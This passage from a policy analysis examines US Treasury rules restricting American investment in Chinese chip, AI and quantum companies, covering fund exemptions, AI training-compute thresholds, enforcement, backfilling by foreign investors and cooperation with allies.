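Limited partners leave investment decisions to a fund's manager, but the Treasury worried that a large American partner might still lend a fund prestige or influence its choices. In June 2024 it proposed two alternative exemptions. One would cover partners who supplied no more than half of a fund's assets, and partners above that level would need a contractual promise to qualify. The other would cover only partners who committed no more than $1 million. ILPA, which represents limited partners, asked the Treasury to exempt those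 who supplied less than 50 percent of a fund's capital.

In their 2024 letter, Bauerle Danzman and colleagues concentrated on the contractual promise required for the exemption. The draft required a promise only that the American partner's own capital would not go into covered deals. They wanted the promise to cover all of the fund's capital.

Suppose a US pension scheme puts $50 million into a $200 million fund whose manager wants to spend $40 million on Chinese chip companies. The manager promises not to use the scheme's money for those deals and pays for them from the other $150 million. The promise doesn't change what the fund buys, and would do so only if the manager wanted to put more than $150 million into covered deals.

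The Treasury kept the narrower promise in the 2024 rule and raised the draft's $1 million limit to $2 million. The stricter version would have made the exemption harder to obtain, because a manager would have had to change the whole fund's strategy to accept one American partner, and some would have turned American money away instead. That might have been acceptable for a programme meant to keep American support out of Chinese chip companies, but foreign partners could have replaced much of the money.

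The June 2024 draft exempted an American who bought out every Chinese owner of a company, provided that the company was no longer covered afterwards. The signatories asked the Treasury to also exempt purchases in third countries that left Chinese owners with a minority stake. For example, an American company could buy 45 percentage points of the 60 percent Chinese holding in a Dutch-registered chip designer. Chinese owners would keep 15 percent, and the firm would no longer count as Chinese under the ownership test. The deal would reduce China's hold on the technology, but the draft would have treated it like any other investment in a Chinese firm.

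The 2024 rule still exempts a buyout only if the American investor buys out all the Chinese owners. The Treasury argued that a full buyout leaves no Chinese owner to benefit from American help. A Chinese owner who kept 15 percent could still benefit, especially with a board seat. An exemption for partial buyouts would therefore need to limit Chinese control as well as ownership, particularly now that the COINS Act has added a test of direction or control.

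Bauerle Danzman and colleagues also asked in 2023 for clearer treatment of conglomerates and of Americans who work for foreign investors. The outline would have applied to Americans who ordered or approved a banned deal "or otherwise" caused it. The June 2024 draft narrowed this to the same senior staff the final rule covers. For conglomerates, the Treasury explained that help given to a parent company probably reaches a subsidiary if the parent depends on that subsidiary financially. In its example, a company holds shares in two covered Chinese firms and earns 30 percent of its net income from one and 21 percent from the other. The company is itself covered because the two shares of income add up to 51 percent.

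Using data from the research firm PitchBook, Bauerle Danzman found in 2024 that US investment in the three sectors, excluding newly built operations, was small and almost exclusively venture capital, and she concluded that an effective American policy had to address it. The 2024 letter's signatories nonetheless urged the government not to make venture capital the only rationale when talking to allies, because foreign officials had said their countries had too little of it to need such rules. Companies' overseas investments also carry security risks, and disclosure practices make them easier to track. The signatories thought allies might accept a simpler system that covered the kinds of investment those countries make in China.

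### AI: from intended use to computing power

AI was the hardest term to define. The Treasury wanted to cover systems that could strengthen China's military, intelligence or surveillance services, but not consumer products. In 2023 it considered banning investment in companies that develop AI software "designed to be exclusively used" for military, intelligence or surveillance purposes, and requiring reports of investment in companies whose software is designed exclusively for purposes such as cybersecurity or controlling robots. It also asked whether "primarily" would be better than "exclusively".

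Bauerle Danzman and colleagues asked the Treasury to change the "exclusively used" standard to match export control concepts. Export controls can restrict a product because of its capabilities, or because the seller knows of a military use, even if it also has civilian customers. An exclusivity test would miss most such products, because a company that sold the same image recognition system to farmers and the army could truthfully say that the system was not exclusively military. A "primarily used" test would have covered more companies, but investors would have had to determine whether a system's main use was military.

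The letter also asked the Treasury to cover frontier models (the most capable AI systems of their time), as defined by technical parameters, and to restrict investment in particular bad actors. The signatories wanted several overlapping protections. A test of intended use alone could miss a general-purpose model that has no military purpose when it is trained but later becomes useful to an army.

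The June 2024 draft largely met these requests. It kept "exclusively" for a system's design but added any system that the company intends for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use. The company that sells to both farmers and the army would now fall under the ban. The US Treasury also proposed thresholds for the number of calculations used to train a model, noting that commenters had recommended technical parameters for frontier models. It did not name those commenters and had received 60 letters on the outline, so the change cannot be credited to this letter alone.

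The Treasury published several possible thresholds and then chose among them:

| Rule | Options in the June 2024 draft | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Report the investment | 10²³, 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations | more than 10²³ |
| Ban, for any model | 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations | more than 10²⁵ |
| Ban, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | 10²³ or 10²⁴ operations | more than 10²⁴ |

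The biological threshold is lower because the Treasury feared that such models could help someone design biological weapons.

An investor can estimate which threshold a company has passed by multiplying its number of chips by their sustained speed and the length of training. Suppose a company trains a model for 30 days on 2,000 chips, each performing 4×10¹⁴ operations a second. Together the chips perform 8×10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 2×10²⁴ over the 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds). The investment is reportable but not banned, unless the company trained the model mainly on biological data or intends it for a banned use. The same chips would pass the reporting threshold after about 35 hours and the threshold for the general ban after about 145 days.

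The two general thresholds are a hundredfold apart, so an investor who misjudges the chips' speed by a third will usually still classify the AI system correctly. Getting honest figures from the company may be harder, and the Treasury asked commenters how investors would get them.

Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. The Treasury asked about specialised models that need less computing because their training data are better, and about techniques that improve a model's performance without a larger training run. A fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models as training becomes more efficient, and will cover more ordinary companies as chips become cheaper. However, an investor can check a number more easily than a developer's intentions.

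The June draft would have banned investments that otherwise only had to be reported if the company was on certain US government lists, such as the Entity List. Bauerle Danzman and colleagues welcomed this but expected it to have little practical effect, because the company must still work on one of the listed technologies. An investor could therefore fund a blacklisted company whose products fell outside the definitions. They recognised that a broader version might require changes to the outbound order. Luong and Weinstein worked at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. CSET's *A Guide to the Proposed Outbound Investment Regulations* describes an earlier proposal from the centre to base the AI ban on existing lists of end users. The 2024 rule kept the draft's narrower approach.

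### The wider AI ban of 2026

The 2026 proposal would drop most of these distinctions by banning investment in any covered company that develops AI. It redefines AI as "Super Intelligence", a term that suggests only the most powerful systems, but the ban would apply regardless of a system's purpose or the computing power used to train it. Under that wording, Americans would be barred from investing in a Chinese company that trains a small model to sort fruit, as well as in one that trains a frontier model.

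A ban this broad removes the problem with the phrase "exclusively used" and the need for investors to count chips. It also conflicts with the aim of leaving consumer products alone. Many Chinese companies now develop some AI, so investors would have to determine whether a retailer or a carmaker counts as an AI developer.

In July 2025, 15 months before the proposal appeared, Bauerle Danzman advised restricting only technologies in which the United States leads. That advice is hard to reconcile with the proposal. If American investors matter mainly for their know-how, they have the most to offer where American companies are ahead. The computing thresholds roughly followed that logic as long as the United States led in the largest models. A ban on all AI would also cover fields in which Chinese companies are level or ahead, where American investors might gain more know-how than they provide.

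### Quantum technology

Bauerle Danzman has written very little about quantum technology. In the 2024 statement, it appears only in notes listing the sectors in two charts, which combine it with chips and AI, and neither joint letter names it as a topic of its comments. According to Bauerle Danzman, US investment in all the charted sectors other than semiconductors came to only about $700 million in 2020, excluding newly built operations.

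The Treasury did revise its quantum definitions in a way that resembles the letter's request on AI. The 2023 outline covered only quantum sensors designed exclusively for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, because similar sensors have uses in medicine and geology. The June 2024 draft dropped "exclusively" and covered any sensor designed or intended for those purposes. A company that makes one sensor for both hospitals and submarines would therefore fall under the ban.

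## Whether the rules can be enforced and whether they work

US investment in China was shrinking well before the 2024 rule took effect. According to PitchBook data that Bauerle Danzman submitted in May 2024, it peaked in 2018 and fell every year after 2021, and by 2023 it was 30 percent of its 2021 value. She thought the likely causes were changes in US policy and the Chinese Communist Party's crackdown on its own technology companies.

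The PitchBook figures leave out greenfield investment. Another database, fdiMarkets, recorded about $120 billion of greenfield investment in China from all foreign countries in 2018 and under $20 billion in 2022. Even the lower figure is probably too high, because fdiMarkets counts projects when companies announce them. US deals in PitchBook totaled less than $60 billion in 2022, about three times the greenfield figure. Only a small part of that went to the sectors covered by the outbound order, mostly as venture capital for chip companies.

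Bauerle Danzman concluded that the problem was modest, especially outside semiconductors, and warned against building a costly system to deal with "a tiny concern". But a small investment can matter if it brings expertise to an important company. Americans also supplied more than half of the foreign investment in China that PitchBook recorded, and an even larger share in the sensitive sectors.

PitchBook collects its data by searching the web, so it misses any deal that does not appear in a regulatory filing, a news article or a press release. The missing deals may well matter most to the government, since a Chinese company that works for the military has good reason not to publicize an American investor.

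Bauerle Danzman raised the lack of data in June 2023 with the investor advisory committee of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Institutional Investor's *U.S.-China Tensions and the Rise of AI Could Lead to More Disclosure*, she argued for ending private funds' reporting exemptions, at least for their holdings in China. She said officials were making policy "without a whole lot of knowledge of the underlying problem". She also argued that disclosure would help investors judge their risks, so fewer would pull out of China indiscriminately.

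Her example was SenseTime, a Chinese facial recognition company that several US venture capital firms backed in 2018. SenseTime later allegedly helped the police monitor the Uyghur population, and before it went public in 2021, the US government barred Americans from trading its securities. Bauerle Danzman said the venture investors had too little control to stop the company from changing its business and could not sell their stakes easily or at low cost.

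The 2024 rule provides only part of the disclosure she wanted. Investors report new deals but not existing holdings, and they notify the Treasury rather than the public. The Treasury had received roughly 100 notifications by October 2026, all for chips or AI, as expected given that nearly all covered quantum investments are banned. That low number is consistent with a modest problem, but it leaves out deals that investors abandoned, concealed or structured to escape the rule.

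### Finding deals that investors do not report

The Amidi case is some evidence that the Treasury can find hidden deals. Officials discovered the unreported Noematrix investment through their regular monitoring, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000*. The stake was worth less than $100,000 and Amidi held it through a Chinese fund, so officials can catch even a small deal made through a foreign subsidiary. The Treasury also runs a tip line. But one discovery is little evidence of how many deals officials have missed, and this one took about 15 months to lead to a fine.

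Share purchases are comparatively easy to find because start-ups like to announce their funding rounds, but a loan or a consulting contract may leave no public trace. Bauerle Danzman expected some investors to turn to such arrangements, and noted that venture capitalists have more freedom than other companies to structure deals to avoid a reporting duty or a ban. Better monitoring would reveal these arrangements, but many would be legal, so the Treasury would have no power to stop them.

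Whether the penalties deter a banned deal depends largely on the chance of being caught. A fund that expects to make $10 million on a forbidden $20 million stake would face a maximum civil fine of $40 million. If discovery also cost the fund its profit, breaking the rule would still make money on average as long as the chance of discovery was below 20 percent. The threat of prison and damage to the fund's reputation would deter many managers at much lower odds. Investors have far less reason to hide a deal they only have to report, because they would risk a large fine to avoid filling in a form.

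Companies can also move out of the rule's reach. At the time of the SEC hearing, the American venture capital firm Sequoia was considering splitting off its Chinese investments. A Chinese fund that has no American owners or managers after such a split can invest as it likes, and it keeps the skills and contacts it gained under American ownership. The Chinese company can move instead, as the start-up Manus did when it went from China to Singapore. The 2026 proposal would make that harder by taking into account where a company does its main work, but it would not affect a fund that has cut its American ties.

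Monitoring all this takes people who understand both the technology and the Chinese market. In their August 2024 letter, Bauerle Danzman and colleagues urged Congress to pay for enough staff, intelligence support and outreach to allies. At the July 2025 hearing of a House Financial Services subcommittee, Representative Bill Foster asked whether attacks on civil servants and budget cuts at the agencies behind CFIUS would hurt recruitment. Bauerle Danzman answered that government had always struggled to attract experts in emerging technology, and that this concern had often come up when she worked on CFIUS cases. Foster later said that the national laboratories, whose scientists advise on such cases, were losing talent because of the Trump administration's actions.

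### Replacing American money and know-how

Even a perfectly enforced ban could fail because of backfilling, in which investors from other countries replace the money and expertise that Americans withdraw. Representative Roger Williams told the hearing that US firms had already left some foreign ventures and that Saudi Arabia and China were stepping in.

Bauerle Danzman argued that other investors could easily replace passive American money, since stock markets outside the United States were worth $62.8 trillion. Replacing $60 billion of US investment, the upper limit for 2022, would take less than a thousandth of that sum. She also cited a projection that the US share of global capital markets would fall from about 42.5 percent to about 27 percent by 2050, which would make a ban on passive investment by the United States alone even weaker.

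The comparison makes American investment look easier to replace than it is. The $62.8 trillion is the value of existing shares, including those on China's own stock markets. The owners of most of these shares have no plan to sell them to back a Chinese start-up. Early-stage technology companies depend on a much smaller group of investors, in which Americans were prominent. The conclusion about passive money still holds, because the Chinese government and Chinese investors can replace much of the lost money themselves.

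Foster similarly suspected that only technology was holding back China's chip manufacturing, because the country was already putting in more capital than it could spend sensibly. If so, a rule that only cut off money would achieve little. Bauerle Danzman agreed that China could "throw a lot of capital at a problem" but said it was less good at using that capital well. China wanted the know-how that came with American investors' money, which was why the outbound programme did not focus on purchases of publicly traded securities.

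Her reply explains the design of the 2024 rule but does not show that it works. The rule can work only if American know-how is hard to replace and Chinese companies cannot get it without an American investor, and neither is certain. A start-up can hire engineers who have worked in California, or pay a consultant who never invests. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of export controls, finds that Chinese firms are obtaining banned technologies, absorbing them and innovating with them. The study concerns technology rather than investors' advice, but it suggests that companies with strong state support find other ways to learn.

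The case for restricting know-how seems strongest for young companies in fields where few people have relevant experience. An investor who has already built a chip design business may save a founder years of mistakes, and a sovereign wealth fund could replace the investor's money much more easily than the advice. An American board member probably matters much less to a large Chinese manufacturer with thousands of engineers.

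### Acting alone or with allies

Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease set out their wider argument against acting alone in *The Illusion of Controls*, which *Foreign Affairs* published on 30 December 2022 with the subtitle "Unilateral Attempts to Contain China's Technology Ambitions Will Fail". They were responding to export controls on advanced chips and supercomputing that the Biden administration had imposed that October. Until then, officials had sought to deny China technology with likely military uses, or technology whose export would end the US advantage in commercial fields that might have such uses. National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. In their view, this goal nearly erased the line between civilian and military uses of advanced chips.

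Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease argued that countries cannot easily turn interdependence into a weapon, especially in supply chains. They were responding to many commentators who thought the United States could use its position in the chip supply chain this way, much as it uses the dollar. US companies dominate some of the software and equipment for designing and making chips, and under the foreign direct product rule, Washington can stop a company in another country from selling China chips made with American equipment. One difficulty, Kilcrease wrote in *War on the Rocks* (2023), is that if other countries do not adopt similar controls, their companies have a strong commercial incentive to sell China what American companies no longer can.

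The essay was about exports, but the problem is worse for investment. A foreign chipmaker that needs American machines has to take US export rules seriously. The only comparable thing an Emirati or Japanese fund investing its own money needs from the United States is access to the dollar, and cutting that off would mean imposing financial sanctions on firms in friendly countries.

The August 2024 letter warned of a high risk that investors from other countries would replace American ones if the United States acted alone. Since foreign officials doubted that their countries needed such rules, the letter proposed letting each country design controls for the kinds of investment it makes in China, instead of having to copy the American system. It also welcomed the Treasury's plan to encourage cooperation through an exception for partners and allies.

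Allies had shown some interest by then. In 2023 the G7 countries endorsed targeted outbound measures as a legitimate way to protect sensitive technologies, and in January 2024 the European Commission proposed monitoring outbound investment before deciding on controls. Bauerle Danzman credited this progress to the narrow focus on national security. In January 2025 the Commission recommended that EU member states review their companies' investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum technology. The recommendation is not binding, and the reviews do not block deals.

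The gap between American and foreign rules could widen. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury worries that its proposed biotechnology ban would keep US drug companies away from Chinese innovation while European and other foreign firms could still invest. Rhodium expects the administration to press trading partners to align their rules, using the economic security clauses in recent trade deals. This pressure might produce laws faster than persuasion, but a government that adopts a rule to protect its exports to the United States has little reason to spend money enforcing it.

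CoCom, the body through which the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to the Soviet bloc, is a precedent. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes mistrust and violations among the allies, even though the Cold War gave them strong reasons to cooperate. In the best-known violation, the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. When Washington extended its own controls to allied companies to make up for weak enforcement, it caused political crises within its alliances.

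Representative Warren Davidson, who chaired the July 2025 hearing, wanted an outbound law with "severe sanctions". The risk of backfilling strengthens the case for sanctions, because the threat of losing access to the dollar also deters investors from other countries. CoCom's history supports Bauerle Danzman's warning that sanctions would divide the allies, but she has not shown that a few sanctions against major military suppliers would do so. Such sanctions could supplement the sector rules where backfilling is the main danger.

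### Clarity, cost and favouritism

Bauerle Danzman organised her July 2025 testimony around five principles for both CFIUS and the outbound programme. She argued that investment security policy should be clear, consistent, contained, collaborative and curious. "Contained" means limited to a narrow set of national security concerns, and "curious" means the government should keep checking whether a policy works.

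Brian Reissaus, the former CFIUS official who had helped develop the outbound order and now advises clients at a law firm, was also mainly concerned about clarity. He told the subcommittee that ambiguities in the rules made compliance harder, and that many in the private sector did not understand exactly what problem the government was trying to solve. Davidson asked how the rules should treat a company like Amazon, which has both a sensitive cloud computing business and an air cargo operation. Reissaus said many companies faced that difficulty. The Treasury has since answered more than 50 frequently asked questions. The answers must help, but the need for so many also suggests that investors could not find them in the rule itself.

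Reissaus thought the rule's drafters had not fully accounted for its costs to American business. He wanted Congress to start with evidence of a defined risk and then assess the effect on harmless investment, as it had done when it reformed CFIUS in 2018. He also said that investors learn from the companies they fund and bring back expertise or access to technology.

Bauerle Danzman made the same point about fields in which the United States is not at the cutting edge, so she wanted limits only where it leads. The proposed biotechnology ban would conflict with that advice if American drug companies have as much to gain from Chinese research as the Treasury's worry about European competitors implies.

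Bauerle Danzman wanted a public procedure for national-interest exemptions so that investors with connections to the administration would get no better treatment than others. Representative Joyce Beatty accused President Trump of disregarding CFIUS's advice on TikTok and U.S. Steel and using investment cases as leverage in trade talks. Representative Andy Barr said it was the Biden administration that had politicised the U.S. Steel case, by opposing the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel shortly before an election. Both complaints concerned foreign investment in the United States, but either party could abuse outbound exemptions in the same way.

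A broader ban increases the temptation. Under a narrow rule, an exemption lets an investor into a few unusual deals. If the Treasury banned investment in every Chinese AI developer, a fund with an exemption could back a promising company without competition from any other American fund. Publishing each exemption promptly would at least let rivals and Congress see who received it and ask why.

### Measuring success

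The July 2025 testimony also listed signs that investment security policy was working:

- the rules cover the deals that create national security risks;
- agencies monitor outbound investment consistently and use their powers as Congress intended;
- US companies understand their duties and can meet them without undue burden;
- allies cooperate closely enough to limit rival countries' progress in military technology;
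- the United States remains a leading destination for foreign investment and stays at the technological frontier.

Most of these signs concern how well the programme runs and whether the American economy stays healthy. Only the sign about allies refers to China's progress, and that sign would be hard to measure. A programme could therefore have clear rules and diligent staff without slowing any Chinese company.

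The Treasury had published nothing about the programme's operation for six months when Beatty asked what it should report. Bauerle Danzman suggested the number of notifications, how officials search for banned deals that nobody reported, and whether they had found any. She added that reviews should, over time, examine the effect on innovation in the restricted technologies. Reissaus wanted to know how many deals the Treasury investigates and what share are violations, since many investigations with few violations would heavily burden investors who had done nothing wrong. The August 2024 letter had already asked the Treasury to commit to public reporting. The count of about 100 notifications and the Amidi fine are a start, but neither shows how often officials investigate lawful deals.

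Bauerle Danzman asked for regular cost-benefit analysis and said Congress should be willing to reverse course if a policy failed or did unacceptable damage. She also warned that frequent changes to the rules make investors uncertain. These concerns conflict somewhat, but Congress could reconcile them by reviewing the evidence often and rarely changing the rules. The COINS Act's seven-year limit will force Congress to decide at least once whether to keep or change them.

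A cost-benefit analysis would have to separate the rule's effects from other influences. Investment had already fallen by 70 percent between 2021 and 2023, so a low total in 2025 or 2026 would not show that the rule had kept money out of China. American innovation is an equally poor measure of the rule's effects, because research budgets, interest rates and the AI boom affect it far more than a programme that receives about five notifications a month.

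A more useful study would compare Chinese start-ups that relied on American investors before 2025 with similar companies that never had any. If the first group then raised as much money and developed its products as quickly as the second, backfilling by other investors would be the likely explanation. If it raised as much money but fell behind technically, that would support Bauerle Danzman's view that American know-how matters more than American capital. The Treasury's notifications could identify some of the American investors, but researchers would also need data on the Chinese companies' later funding, hiring and products.
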